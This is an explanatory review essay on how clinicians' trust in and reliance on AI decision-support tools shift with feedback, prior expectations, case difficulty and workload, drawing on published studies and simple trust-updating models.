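# How clinicians' trust in AI decision support changes with workload and diagnostic difficulty, and what simulation models can show

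## Trust, reliance and what clinical decision support asks of a clinician

AI decision support is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, a risk score or a recommendation for a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 27 studies of such tools, whose uses include recommending treatment for sepsis, dosing antibiotics, reading trauma X-rays and diagnosing skin disease. What happens to the patient depends partly on the tool's accuracy and partly on whether the clinician acts on its output. How readily clinicians do so depends on how busy they are, how hard the case is, how well the tool has performed before and what they expected of it. Researchers study this by observing clinicians or by building computer simulations of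 them.

Suppose a hospital doctor is halfway through an evening shift with eighteen patients on her list. A tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rates one of them as high risk. She examined him an hour ago and thought he had a mild chest infection. She can order blood cultures and antibiotics, as the tool recommends, dismiss the alert, or check his chart and examine him again, which would take ten minutes that her other patients need.

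Her position is common. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians often bypassed the sepsis alert in the Epic electronic record when it conflicted with their own assessment or interrupted urgent work. In *Implementing a sepsis prediction score in out-of-hours primary care*, some general practitioners who tried a much simpler score felt that it rated patients as sicker than they seemed in person.

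Trust is what a doctor thinks of the tool, and reliance is whether she acts on its advice. Checking is the effort she puts into verifying a recommendation before she acts. The usual definition of trust comes from Lee and See's (2004) *Trust in automation: Designing for appropriate reliance*, a review that covers autopilots and factory controllers as well as trust between people. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable.

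Researchers have not always distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, an action. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of thirty years of work, lists rival definitions of trust as a willingness, a belief, a feeling and even reliance itself. Defining trust as reliance is a poor choice because it rules out studying whether the two diverge. Lee and See give good reason to expect that they do, since reliance depends on workload, self-confidence and available time as well as trust. Someone may trust an automated system and intend to use it, but never have time to switch it on. It seems just as possible that a doctor on a busy ward would follow a tool she distrusts because checking it would take too long.

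### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

The aim is calibrated trust, which matches how often a tool is right on the kind of case at hand. Both too much trust and too little can cause harm. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Calibrated trust should lead to what Lee and See call appropriate reliance, in which people use the automation where it is capable, and only there.

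A single recommendation therefore has four possible outcomes. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a count for each. In the study, 59 nurses and 9 physicians each read 21 short written cases and had to accept or reject an AI recommendation for each case. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong.

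| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance: 568 of 680 (84%) | Under-reliance: 112 of 680 (16%) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance, also called automation bias: 374 of 748 (50%) | Appropriate rejection: 374 of 748 (50%) |

These percentages don't reliably indicate what would happen on a real ward. A hospital would be unlikely to buy a tool that is wrong in more than half its cases, and the participants came from a paid online panel that didn't verify their credentials. Half of them also worked under a 45-second limit, and Choudhury and colleagues counted this group's 50 missing answers as rejections. Without those answers, participants rejected 13% of the right advice and accepted 52% of the wrong advice, so the coding rule makes little difference to the results.

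The table also shows why a single figure for "use of the tool" gives so little information. These participants accepted 942 of 1,428 recommendations, or 66%. A group that accepted every correct recommendation and a third of the incorrect ones would have had nearly the same acceptance rate but done far less harm.

### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Questionnaires are the standard instrument for measuring trust, though interviews are more common in this field than surveys or experiments. Of the 27 studies in the review by Tun and colleagues, 16 were purely qualitative. Questionnaires differ in what they ask about. Choudhury and colleagues had participants rate every recommendation from 1 to 7 on how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. The third item is closer to an intention than to an attitude, so their trust score includes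 a little of the behaviour that one might want to compare it with.

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) measured trust in the tool as a whole. After the task, participants answered five items, including "I believe in the system." Such a score cannot show whether a clinician trusts the tool on easy cases but doubts it on hard ones.

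Measuring reliance requires a record of behaviour. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the clinician's final decision matches the tool's advice. It is also the easiest to misread. Küper and colleagues could show why because they recorded clinicians' judgements before showing them any advice. In their study, 223 dermatologists each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", then saw the AI's rating and could move the slider. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate and set it to be wrong on 5 of the 24 images.

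Adding up the published counts, the final answers agreed with the AI in 3,611 of 5,352 cases, or 67%. Most of that agreement owed nothing to the AI. In 2,847 cases the dermatologist had been right from the start, the AI was right too, and nothing changed. The informative cases are the 1,953 in which dermatologist and AI began on different sides, and there the dermatologists came over to the AI's side 221 times, or 11%. (These figures are slightly rough. Küper and colleagues scored any answer near the middle of the slider as wrong, so some of the "disagreements" were indecision.)

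Switching after advice is therefore a better measure than agreement, and it gets better still when researchers separate right advice from wrong. Küper and colleagues report two such rates:

- When the dermatologist was wrong and the AI right, the dermatologist switched in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). A low figure here signals under-reliance.
- When the dermatologist was right and the AI wrong, the dermatologist stood firm in 487 of 569 cases (86%). A low figure here would signal over-reliance.

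These dermatologists' accuracy rose from about 64% to about 65% with the AI's help, but it would have reached 79% if they had copied every recommendation instead of using their own judgment.

The same counts show that clinicians who gave a wrong answer after wrong advice, like those in the table above, were not necessarily misled by it. When the AI was wrong, the dermatologists' final answers were also wrong in 625 of 1,115 cases, or 56%, compared with 50% among Choudhury's nurses and physicians. But in 543 of those 625 cases, the dermatologist had already been wrong before seeing the advice. Dermatologists switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 82 cases. Choudhury and colleagues collected no answers before the advice, so it is unknown how many of their 374 wrong acceptances were due to the AI and how many were mistakes the participants would have made alone. Both kinds of error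 are bad for the patient, but trusting the tool less would prevent only those due to the AI.

Where clinicians answer on a scale, researchers can also measure how far the advice moved them. The weight of advice is the shift in the clinician's answer divided by the shift that would have brought it all the way to the tool's:

weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

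If the doctor on the evening shift first puts the risk of sepsis at 30%, the tool puts it at 80% and she settles on 40%, she has moved 10 of the 50 points between her estimate and the tool's, which is a weight of 0.2. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, 1 means that she adopted it fully, and a negative value means that she moved away from it. Küper and colleagues found an average weight of roughly 0.1, which was slightly higher for correct advice than for incorrect advice. The weight can't be calculated when the first estimate equals the advice, and like the agreement rate, it doesn't measure whether the advice deserved any weight.

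Hospitals seldom record a clinician's first impression, so studies of real practice tend to use the override rate, the share of recommendations that clinicians reject. But an override can be correct. In *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)*, clinicians admitted 6.3% of the chest-pain patients rated low risk by the HEART score, which is a bedside checklist, not an AI tool. After adjustment for the score and for major illnesses, the admitted patients had more than five times the odds of a major cardiac event within 30 days compared with those who were not admitted. The clinicians had evidently noticed something that the score did not capture.

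Clinicians may dismiss an alert because they have already done what it recommends. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, 68.7% of the 67 trainees who found their hospital's sepsis tools unhelpful said that the alert was redundant because septic patients already had the right orders in place. Anyone using a log of dismissals to measure disagreement would wrongly count those trainees as rejecting advice they had already carried out.

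### Low trust and frequent reliance in the same person

Suppose a doctor gives a tool 2 out of 7 on every item of a trust questionnaire. In one month she sees 100 of its recommendations, and in 80 cases she would have done the same thing unaided. Of the other 20, she follows 5, on nights when she has no time to check, and rejects 15. Her agreement rate is 85% and her override rate 15%, and a manager who saw only those numbers would conclude that she trusts the tool. Her switching rate of 25% (5 out of 20) suggests that she doesn't, and her questionnaire scores show this more directly.

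Observed clinicians show something like this pattern, at least as a group. The fifth case in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment was the first with a wrong recommendation. Average trust in that recommendation was about 3.5 on the 7-point scale, below the midpoint, but 28 of the 68 participants accepted it. Over the whole experiment, after adjustment for other factors, participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than right ones, even before they learned which were which, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. These are averages, so the participants who accepted a wrong recommendation may have been the ones who trusted it. The researchers did not test the link from trust to acceptance within individuals.

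Küper and colleagues tested the link across individuals and found that dermatologists who reported more trust gave the advice more weight, but trust explained only about 6% of the differences in that weight. Those with higher trust switched to right advice more often, but they also resisted wrong advice less. A questionnaire score is therefore weak evidence about behaviour, and a rise in the score does not by itself show that clinicians are using advice better.

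Much of the literature nonetheless measures clinicians' trust but not their behaviour. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covered 57 studies, of which 28 reported gains in trust, confidence or willingness to adopt a tool, and 11 reported a favourable change in what clinicians did. Many of the studies that reported no such change in behaviour probably never measured it.

### Workload and the two kinds of difficulty

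Workload means the demands on a clinician's time and attention. Researchers either count it, in patients, alerts or minutes, or ask clinicians to rate it. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* counted 895 automated sepsis alerts for 406 patients over three months in one paediatric intensive care unit, and 54% of the alerts were repeats. In the survey of trainees, which used self-reports, 67.2% of those who found the sepsis tools unhelpful complained of excessive alerting. Counts and ratings can differ, since thirty alerts on a quiet night may feel less demanding than ten during a resuscitation.

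Some surveys that mention workload don't measure it. *Clinicians' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence* found more trust among clinicians who believed that AI reduces their workload, but that belief is an opinion about the tool's effect, not a measure of how busy they were.

Diagnostic difficulty is how likely a case is to be misjudged, and it can differ between a clinician and a software tool. The man with the chest infection may be hard for the doctor to diagnose because his early signs are faint, but easier for software that detects a slow drift in his blood results. Another patient may look plainly ill at the bedside, while software that reads only the chart lacks the information to detect his illness because nobody has entered his temperature yet. A clinician who trusts the tool more on cases she finds hard does well if the tool is usually right about those cases. If the tool is often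 wrong about them too, she relies on it more in the cases where it is likely to fail.

Experiments usually capture how case difficulty affects the clinician, but not how it affects the AI. Choudhury and colleagues asked participants how hard each case would be to diagnose without AI. They had ChatGPT draft wrong recommendations and placed these at fixed points in the sequence of cases. Küper and colleagues chose at random which images their AI would misread, regardless of difficulty. Both methods are sound experimental practice, but neither study can show what happens when a tool's errors cluster on hard cases, as a real tool's errors presumably do.

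### Where trust comes from

Workload and difficulty are both part of a scheme that most writers on the subject take from Hoff and Bashir's *Trust in automation: Integrating empirical evidence on factors that influence trust*. Hoff and Bashir reviewed 127 experiments on people working with automated systems, from January 2002 to June 2013, and sorted the sources of variation in trust into three layers. Browne, Bakker and colleagues (2022) apply the scheme to medicine in *Trust in Clinical AI*.

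Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust, whatever the tool. Age, culture and personality influence it. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists with a stronger propensity to trust technology reported more trust in the AI, which in turn led them to give its advice somewhat more weight.

Situational trust varies with the circumstances of use. Browne and colleagues list workload, task difficulty, and the clinician's own expertise and attention as factors. The stakes seem to matter too. Of 57 clinicians surveyed in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 75% said they would trust AI for stable patients on a ward and 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. The survey recorded stated attitudes, and the same clinicians might act differently when given a recommendation at an intensive-care bedside.

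Learned trust comes from experience and has two parts. Initial learned trust exists before the clinician first uses the tool, and is based on the tool's reputation, training sessions and experience with similar products. Together with the clinician's disposition, it makes up her prior expectations. Dynamic learned trust changes during use, as the tool proves right or wrong from case to case.

The layers mix in any one clinician, which makes field data hard to interpret. If the doctor on the evening shift trusts the sepsis tool less in December than in June, the cause could be a winter of full wards, a run of sicker patients, two memorable false alarms, or all of these, and each may contribute to the others. A simulation model is one way to reason about how such causes interact. The modeller writes rules for how each quantity changes, such as how much trust drops after a wrong recommendation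 and how much checking drops when the ward is full, and a computer applies them repeatedly to work out their consequences. The output shows what would happen if the rules described clinicians accurately, but testing whether they do requires data from clinicians.

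## How right and wrong advice changes trust from case to case

Dynamic learned trust is the part of trust that changes during use, one case at a time. The doctor on the evening shift starts with an expectation, perhaps that the sepsis tool is right about patients like hers somewhat more often than not. The tool flags the man with the chest infection, and she follows the advice or rejects it. If she later finds out whether he had sepsis, she compares the outcome with her expectation and trusts the tool a little more or a little less at the next alert.

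A clinician often won't find out whether a sepsis alert was right. Suppose she gives the patient antibiotics and he recovers. He may have had early sepsis that the drugs cured, or a mild infection that would have cleared anyway. If she dismisses the alert and he deteriorates two days later, another doctor will probably be looking after him. She can learn only from errors she notices or is told about, and an error she misses looks to her like good advice. She can also mistake good advice for an error. If she is sure that the patient is well, she may trust the tool less because of a warning that was right.

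### A simple updating rule

Trust can be written as a number T between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A simple rule for how it changes has two parts:

after advice that seems right: new T = T + a(1 − T)

after a noticed error: new T = T − bT

One good experience closes a fraction a of the gap between current and full trust, and one noticed error removes a fraction b of current trust. Both fractions lie between 0 and 1, so T stays in that range too.

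With the invented values a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, suppose the doctor's trust starts at T = 0.60. Noticing one error lowers it by 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, to 0.48. The next recommendation seems right and raises it by 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.026, to 0.506. Further good recommendations raise it to 0.531, 0.554, 0.576 and 0.598, and only the sixth, at 0.618, takes it past its starting point. If she had missed the error, it would have counted as good advice and raised her trust to 0.62 instead of lowering it to 0.48.

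Under this rule, an error lowers trust most, and takes longest to recover from, when trust is high. A doctor whose trust is 0.90 falls to 0.72 after one error and needs 21 good recommendations to get back above 0.90. A doctor who starts at 0.30 falls to 0.24 and needs two to get back above 0.30.

Setting b above a is a common assumption with some support. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, cite earlier work in which a system's failures affected trust more than its successes did. But a modeller who builds this asymmetry into a simulation can't count it as a finding. Hani, Margondai and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Machine*, simulated 24,000 drivers who each made 1,000 decisions with an automated driving assistant. They gave the drivers an average learning rate of 0.30 after errors and 0.10 after successes,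 and reported that trust fell more sharply after errors than it rose after successes, "confirming asymmetric updating." Those learning rates almost guaranteed that result, so the simulation is not evidence that real drivers or clinicians behave this way.

### Trust as a Beta distribution

The simple rule has no memory. A doctor at 0.60 after two cases and a doctor at 0.60 after two hundred respond identically to the next error, which seems unlikely. Guo and Yang (2021), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming*, proposed a model for people working with robots that avoids this. It represents trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Here α can be read as accumulated good experience and β as accumulated bad experience. The expected level of trust is the mean of the curve:

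T = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight to β. Making the failure weight larger gives the same asymmetry as setting b above a.

The starting values of α and β, called the prior, encode what a person expects before using the tool. Their ratio sets the level of trust, and their sum sets how firm it is. A doctor who starts with α = 6 and β = 4 and another who starts with α = 60 and β = 40 both have T = 0.60 and might give the same answers on a questionnaire. If a success adds 1 to α and a noticed error adds 2.5 to β (invented values again), one error lowers the first doctor's trust to 6/12.5 = 0.48 but the second's only to 60/102.5 = 0.585.

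Applied to the first of these doctors, the two models agree about a single early error and then part ways:

| Starting from T = 0.60 | Simple rule | Beta model |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after one noticed error | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Good recommendations needed to pass 0.60 again | 6 | 4 |
| Trust after one error, then six good recommendations | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Trust after six good recommendations, then one error | 0.56 | 0.65 |
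| Effect of one error after 100 good recommendations | 0.998 to 0.798 | 0.964 to 0.942 |

The simple rule gives recent cases the most weight, while the Beta model counts only the totals, regardless of order. The last row matters most for a hospital, because a tool that has been in use for a year will eventually make a conspicuous mistake in front of a clinician who has seen it succeed a hundred times. The simple rule predicts that she will lose a fifth of her trust, and the Beta model predicts that her trust will barely change. The experiments with clinicians described below are too short to show which prediction is right, since the longest had 21 cases.

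### People who see outcomes and people who don't

If people learn only from errors they discover, hiding the outcomes should stop the learning. Ahn and colleagues tested this with 1,511 workers from two online panels, who were members of the public rather than clinicians. Each worker read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. The workers then saw the same couples again with a prediction from an AI that was right about 79% of the time, and could revise their estimates. In three of the six conditions, workers also saw what each couple had decided before moving on to the next. The conditions also differed in whether the AI's prediction came with an explanation.

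Ahn and colleagues measured the weight of advice, which they call "behavioral trust" although it measures reliance. Showing workers the outcomes raised it by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, plausibly because the AI was on average a better judge than the workers and the outcomes let them discover this. Explanations had no reliable effect.

Some of the rise may have had little to do with trust, however. The share of answers that went beyond the AI's prediction (for example, moving from 50% to 90% when the AI predicted 70%) rose from 8.5% without feedback to 21.3% with it. Feedback showed workers that every couple's outcome was either yes or no, so they may have learned to give more extreme answers. That would raise the average weight of advice even if their opinion of the AI stayed the same. The share of answers that moved away from the AI's prediction also rose, from 3.2%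 to 6.6%. With both kinds of answer more common, feedback reduced errors only modestly in the first experiment, and the reduction in the second was small enough to be due to chance.

The case-by-case results are more direct evidence of how workers update their trust. Ahn and colleagues examined what workers did after moving towards an AI prediction that was worse than their own first estimate. Workers who saw outcomes relied less on the AI in the next case, while the same bad advice had no detectable effect on the next case for workers who didn't see outcomes. This analysis was exploratory, but the comparison is a good one because both groups received the same predictions.

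Clinicians may respond differently. A worker who misjudged a couple lost a few cents of a bonus and learned the answer at once. A doctor who follows bad advice may harm someone, which could affect her trust more, but she may not learn the outcome for days, or ever. The outcome can also mislead her. If a tool estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 30% and he turns out not to have it, the tool didn't make a mistake, but a doctor who remembers only the alarm may think it did.

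### Nurses and physicians over 21 cases

Choudhury and colleagues told nurses and physicians immediately after each case whether the AI's recommendation had been right, which hospitals can seldom do. Participants gained 10 points if they had judged the recommendation correctly and lost 10 if they had not. The study used two series of 21 cases, with 34 participants in each. Both series began with four right recommendations followed by two wrong ones.

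In the first series, average trust rose from 5.04 on the 7-point scale at case 1 to 5.38 at case 4, then dropped to 3.56 at case 5, where the first wrong recommendation appeared. In the second series, it was 4.80 at case 1 and 3.54 at case 5. Participants rated each recommendation before they learned whether it was right, so learning that the AI had been wrong could affect their ratings only from case 6 onwards. When they gave the low ratings at case 5, either the recommendation or the case itself must have looked doubtful to them.

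After that, the two series diverged. In the first, trust declined by an average of 0.056 points per case, or about 1.1 points from start to finish, and ended at 3.21. In the second, trust showed no downward trend and ended at 4.32. Both groups received the same number of wrong recommendations, so a tool's error rate alone doesn't determine how trust changes. The series also used different cases and a different order of right and wrong advice after case 8, and only the second had the 45-second time limit. Choudhury and colleagues can't tell which of these differences mattered.

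The simple rule fits these ratings poorly with a = 0.05 and b = 0.20. On a 0-to-1 scale, trust in both series began at about 0.65. By the final rating, participants had learned of at least ten errors. Whatever the order of the later cases, the rule would have lowered trust to 0.32 or less (below 3 on the 7-point scale). The first series ended slightly above that level and the second far above it. A smaller b would fit better, but the rule describes trust in a tool, and participants were rating single recommendations, some of which were visibly sensible. A clinician could have lost trust in the AI and still given a high rating to advice that matched her own judgment.

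Ratings carried over somewhat from one case to the next. Each extra point a participant gave the previous recommendation predicted a rating about 0.27 points higher for the current one, after adjustment for whether it was right, how hard the case seemed and other factors. This would fit with people updating a running impression of the tool, but it could also arise if some people score generously or harshly for a few cases at a time. Choudhury and colleagues rightly decline to call it proof of a causal effect. The speed-dating experiment offers some evidence that feedback plays a part, since following the AI in one case predicted following it in the next only among workers who saw outcomes.

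### Does trust collapse after errors?

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* gives little support for its claim of "trust collapse after exposure to errors", in which trust fell significantly even when the AI performed within expected bounds. The review makes the claim in one sentence, without figures, and cites two studies, neither of which supports it well. If the claim were true, hospitals would have reason to worry about ordinary, unavoidable mistakes.

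Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recruited 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, so fewer than half were practising clinicians. Each participant looked for fractures and other abnormalities in three X-ray examinations drawn at random from a set of 21. For each examination, they saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, then the AI's decision and its confidence as a percentage. They rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 5 before seeing any of its output, after each examination and at the end.

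Average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. A drop of 0.7 points on a 5-point range is a clear decline, but "collapse" is a strong word for it. Rainey and colleagues report these averages without a statistical test, and 16 of the 94 participants gave no final rating, so the starting and final averages cover slightly different groups of people.

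The AI also performed worse than anyone would have expected, so it was appropriate to trust it less. It had done well on test images from the collection used to train it, but it was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations (57%). In one, it missed an abnormality and gave its wrong answer with 99.3% confidence.

It is harder to explain why the participants came to trust the AI less, because Rainey and colleagues never told them the true diagnoses. They could only compare the AI's verdicts with their own readings, which were right just 52% of the time before they saw any AI output. Some of the verdicts they took for errors must have been correct. Their accuracy rose to 61% after they saw the AI's verdicts, so they came to trust the tool less even though it was, on balance, helping them.

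With the same invented a and b, the simple rule predicts that a student who starts at 4.1 out of 5, or 0.82, and notices one error in three examinations will end between 0.67 and 0.69. The observed figure was 0.68. This match is probably luck, because those values did not fit the 21-case experiment, and a modeller with two adjustable numbers and so few observations can fit almost any decline.

The review's other source, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), studied 38 intensive care physicians. The setting was far more realistic, with a mannequin for a patient, a bedside monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician prescribed fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure for six simulated patients with sepsis, before and after seeing a dose supposedly recommended by an AI. Four of the six recommendations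 were safe, and two were dangerously high or low.

The study was designed to test whether physicians catch unsafe advice. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. The study's stated objectives did not include measuring how trust changed over the six cases, so it provides weak evidence about whether trust collapsed.

The physicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, about 44 of 152, which shows how easily a clinician can perceive an error where the researchers saw none. If each of those counted as a noticed error, a tool that gave only safe advice would still lose trust in more than a quarter of cases. Some of these physicians may have been right to object, since the best dose in sepsis is often unclear, but the effect on their trust would be the same either way.

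### What clinicians expect before they start

A clinician's expectation of an AI comes partly from what she has been told about it. Ahn and colleagues cite experiments in which both the stated and the observed accuracy affected people's trust. Festor and colleagues told their physicians that the AI had performed well on past patient records but had not yet been tested on new patients. Statements like this give a clinician a starting level of trust, and in the Beta model their effect depends on how much experience with the AI she treats them as equivalent to.

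Suppose a supplier tells a doctor that the sepsis tool is right 95% of the time, and she then notices three errors in her first ten cases. If she gives the claim the weight of 20 cases (α = 19, β = 1), her trust falls from 0.95 to 0.75, using the same weights as before. If she gives it the weight of 200 cases, her trust falls only to 0.92. A firm prior stops her from giving up on a good tool after a bad week, but it delays her discovery of the problem if the claim is false. The AI in Rainey and colleagues' study did well in the laboratory and badly on hospital images, so even an honest statement of its test accuracy would have misled its users.

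Expectations also come from beliefs about machines in general. Psychologists use the term "perfect automation schema" for the belief that automation should be almost flawless, together with a tendency to see any error as a sign that the whole system is broken. Someone who accepts that colleagues make mistakes may still hold software to this standard. In the simple rule, a clinician with this schema has a high starting T and a large b. If her T is 0.95 and her b is 0.50, one noticed error cuts her trust to 0.475, just below the 0.48 of a colleague who started at 0.60 and lost a fifth.

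It is unclear how many clinicians think this way. The radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' study rated their trust at around 4 out of 5 before seeing any of the AI's output, which suggests high hopes, but a general rating doesn't show whether they expected perfection. Rainey and colleagues recommend that training include cases in which the AI is wrong, so that users don't base their expectations on a manufacturer's best examples. This would probably soften the first disappointment, although their experiment didn't test it.

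### Whether early trust fades

In both models, the effect of initial expectations shrinks with experience, but at different speeds. Suppose two doctors start with trust of 0.80 and 0.40 and see the same 20 recommendations, of which 18 seem right and 2 are errors that both notice. Under the simple rule, the gap between them narrows from 0.40 to 0.10. Under the Beta model, it narrows to 0.12 if each doctor's prior is worth 10 cases, but only to 0.33 if it is worth 100. The assumption that both notice the same errors may be the least realistic part, since the doctor with more trust has less reason to look for them.

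There is little evidence from clinicians. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, participants who more strongly intended to use AI in their practice at the outset gave higher trust ratings later. Each extra point of intention on a 5-point scale went with 0.39 more points of trust on a 7-point scale. This figure is an average over all 21 cases, so the difference could have been large at first and gone by the end. The association was clear only in the second series. Participants' general trust in AI, rated before the first case, did not clearly predict their later ratings once the analysis allowed for intention. A hospital that surveys its staff before introducing a tool might therefore learn more by asking whether they want to use it than whether they trust AI.

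Studies outside medicine suggest that early poor performance can have a lasting effect on trust. Choudhury and colleagues cite Rittenberg and colleagues (2024), who found in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* that people who had used a poorly performing system were slow to trust it again, and that trust sometimes fell even as the system improved. The Beta model with fixed weights can't easily produce that fall in trust, because in the model every success raises trust. The model would need an added assumption that people discount later successes after a bad start, or notice fewer of them.

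Festor and colleagues made the first recommendation safe for every physician to establish a baseline of trust. This was a reasonable precaution, but it means that none of their physicians started with an unsafe recommendation. A direct test of whether order matters would give two groups of clinicians the same cases and the same errors, with the errors early for one group and late for the other. If both groups ended with equal trust, the Beta model would be adequate. Lower trust in the group with late errors would favour the simple rule, and lower trust in the group with early errors would mean that neither model is enough.

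## How workload changes trust and checking

A clinician learns only from the errors she notices, so having less time to check can affect both her current decision and how much she learns about the tool. On a quiet evening, the doctor with the sepsis tool can spend ten minutes checking each alert. If she gets four alerts in a busy hour, checking them all would take forty minutes, so she checks one and decides about the other three without checking.

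An overloaded clinician may respond to AI alerts in two opposite ways. She may follow the advice because it saves her from working out an answer (acceptance by default), or she may close the alerts because each one takes more of her time (dismissal by default). *Aligning incentives*, a 2025 commentary on AI adoption, contains a possible reason for each: overloaded clinicians fall back on mental shortcuts, and AI output on an already crowded screen may overload them further.

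Some invented numbers show how different the results would be. Suppose that checking always reveals whether advice is right, and that the doctor checks 80% of recommendations on quiet shifts and 20% on busy ones. Only her treatment of unchecked advice varies:

| | Right advice followed, quiet → busy | Wrong advice followed, quiet → busy |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance by default** (follows 90% of unchecked advice) | 98% → 92% | 18% → 72% |
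| **Dismissal by default** (follows 10% of unchecked advice) | 82% → 28% | 2% → 8% |

Checking falls equally in both rows. In the top row the extra harm comes mostly from over-reliance, and in the bottom row from under-reliance.

Her trust may change too. If she accepts by default, she misses errors that she would have caught on a quiet shift, so her trust could rise over a busy month even though the tool has not improved. If she dismisses by default, she learns little about the tool's accuracy but remembers the interruptions, so her trust could fall even if the tool makes no errors.

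A clinician probably defaults to whichever response takes less work. Accepting a number from a tool is easier than estimating it herself. Closing a sepsis alert takes a click, while following it means ordering blood cultures and antibiotics. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why experiments with on-screen estimates tend to find that people accept them, while studies of alerts tend to find that people dismiss them.

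### Surveys of workload and trust

*Clinicians' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence* analysed a 2021 survey of 265 US clinicians and found that those who expected AI to reduce their workload tended to trust it more. The path coefficient, which measures the strength of a link in a statistical model (0 means no link), was 0.660 between expected workload reduction and trust. It was 0.739 between expected workload reduction and a favourable view of AI-driven decisions, but only 0.109 between trust and that view, small enough to be due to chance. These clinicians' interest in using AI for decisions seems to have had more to do with expecting less work than with trusting AI.

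Only 45 of the 265 clinicians (17%) had used AI in their practice, so most were describing what they hoped it would do. All the answers came from one questionnaire, and someone who likes the idea of AI may give favourable answers throughout. The paper's discussion describes "a negative relationship between trust and workload", but the survey couldn't have shown one because it didn't measure how busy the clinicians were.

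Evidence about workload itself is thin. Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, reviewed 40 studies, including one on how cognitive workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them) affect clinicians' willingness to use an AI system. In their summary table, they report that trust fell as cognitive workload rose, but they give no sample size or effect size. The table doesn't show whether the drop was large enough to matter or whether the clinicians also followed less of the system's advice.

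*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) cites earlier work claiming that physicians under cognitive load reject algorithmic advice more often, to preserve their autonomy. That would mean they dismiss advice by default. The paper's own simulation doesn't test this, because its rule for whether simulated psychologists confirm the AI's rating has no term for workload. The rule gives confirmation a preset weight of 0.7 for the highest-risk patients and 0.2 for the lowest.

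### Alert fatigue

The most detailed evidence for dismissal predates current AI tools. When clinicians receive too many alerts, they respond to them less, which is usually called alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) noted in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* that the term has two meanings. One is overload, in which a clinician has too much information and too little time to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as the clinician gets used to it. A hospital would treat overload by showing fewer alerts and desensitisation by changing how they look.

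Ancker and colleagues looked for both in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The software followed fixed rules, not AI. It issued nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Acceptance of drug warnings was below 1%, too low to show much of a pattern, so the useful results concern reminders:

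- **Amount of work.** Clinicians with more patient visits per year were no less likely to accept reminders.
- **Reminders per visit.** Each additional reminder per visit went with a 30% lower acceptance rate.
- **Repetition.** About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders were repeats, shown to the same clinician for the same patient in the same year. Each rise of five percentage points in that share went with a 10% lower acceptance rate.
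- **Time since launch.** Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders showed no pattern of decline over the months, which counts against desensitisation. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to one kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so the question was still open.

These figures fit overload better than desensitisation, but they don't show that clinicians came to distrust the reminders. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit and accepted 19% of them, or about 0.6 per visit. If she only has time to act on 0.6 reminders per visit, one more reminder would lower her acceptance rate by 24%, most of the 30% drop, with no change in her attitude. Clinicians may also be right to reject repeated reminders more often. A doctor who declined a vaccine reminder in March because the patient refused the vaccine has good reason to dismiss it again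 in June.

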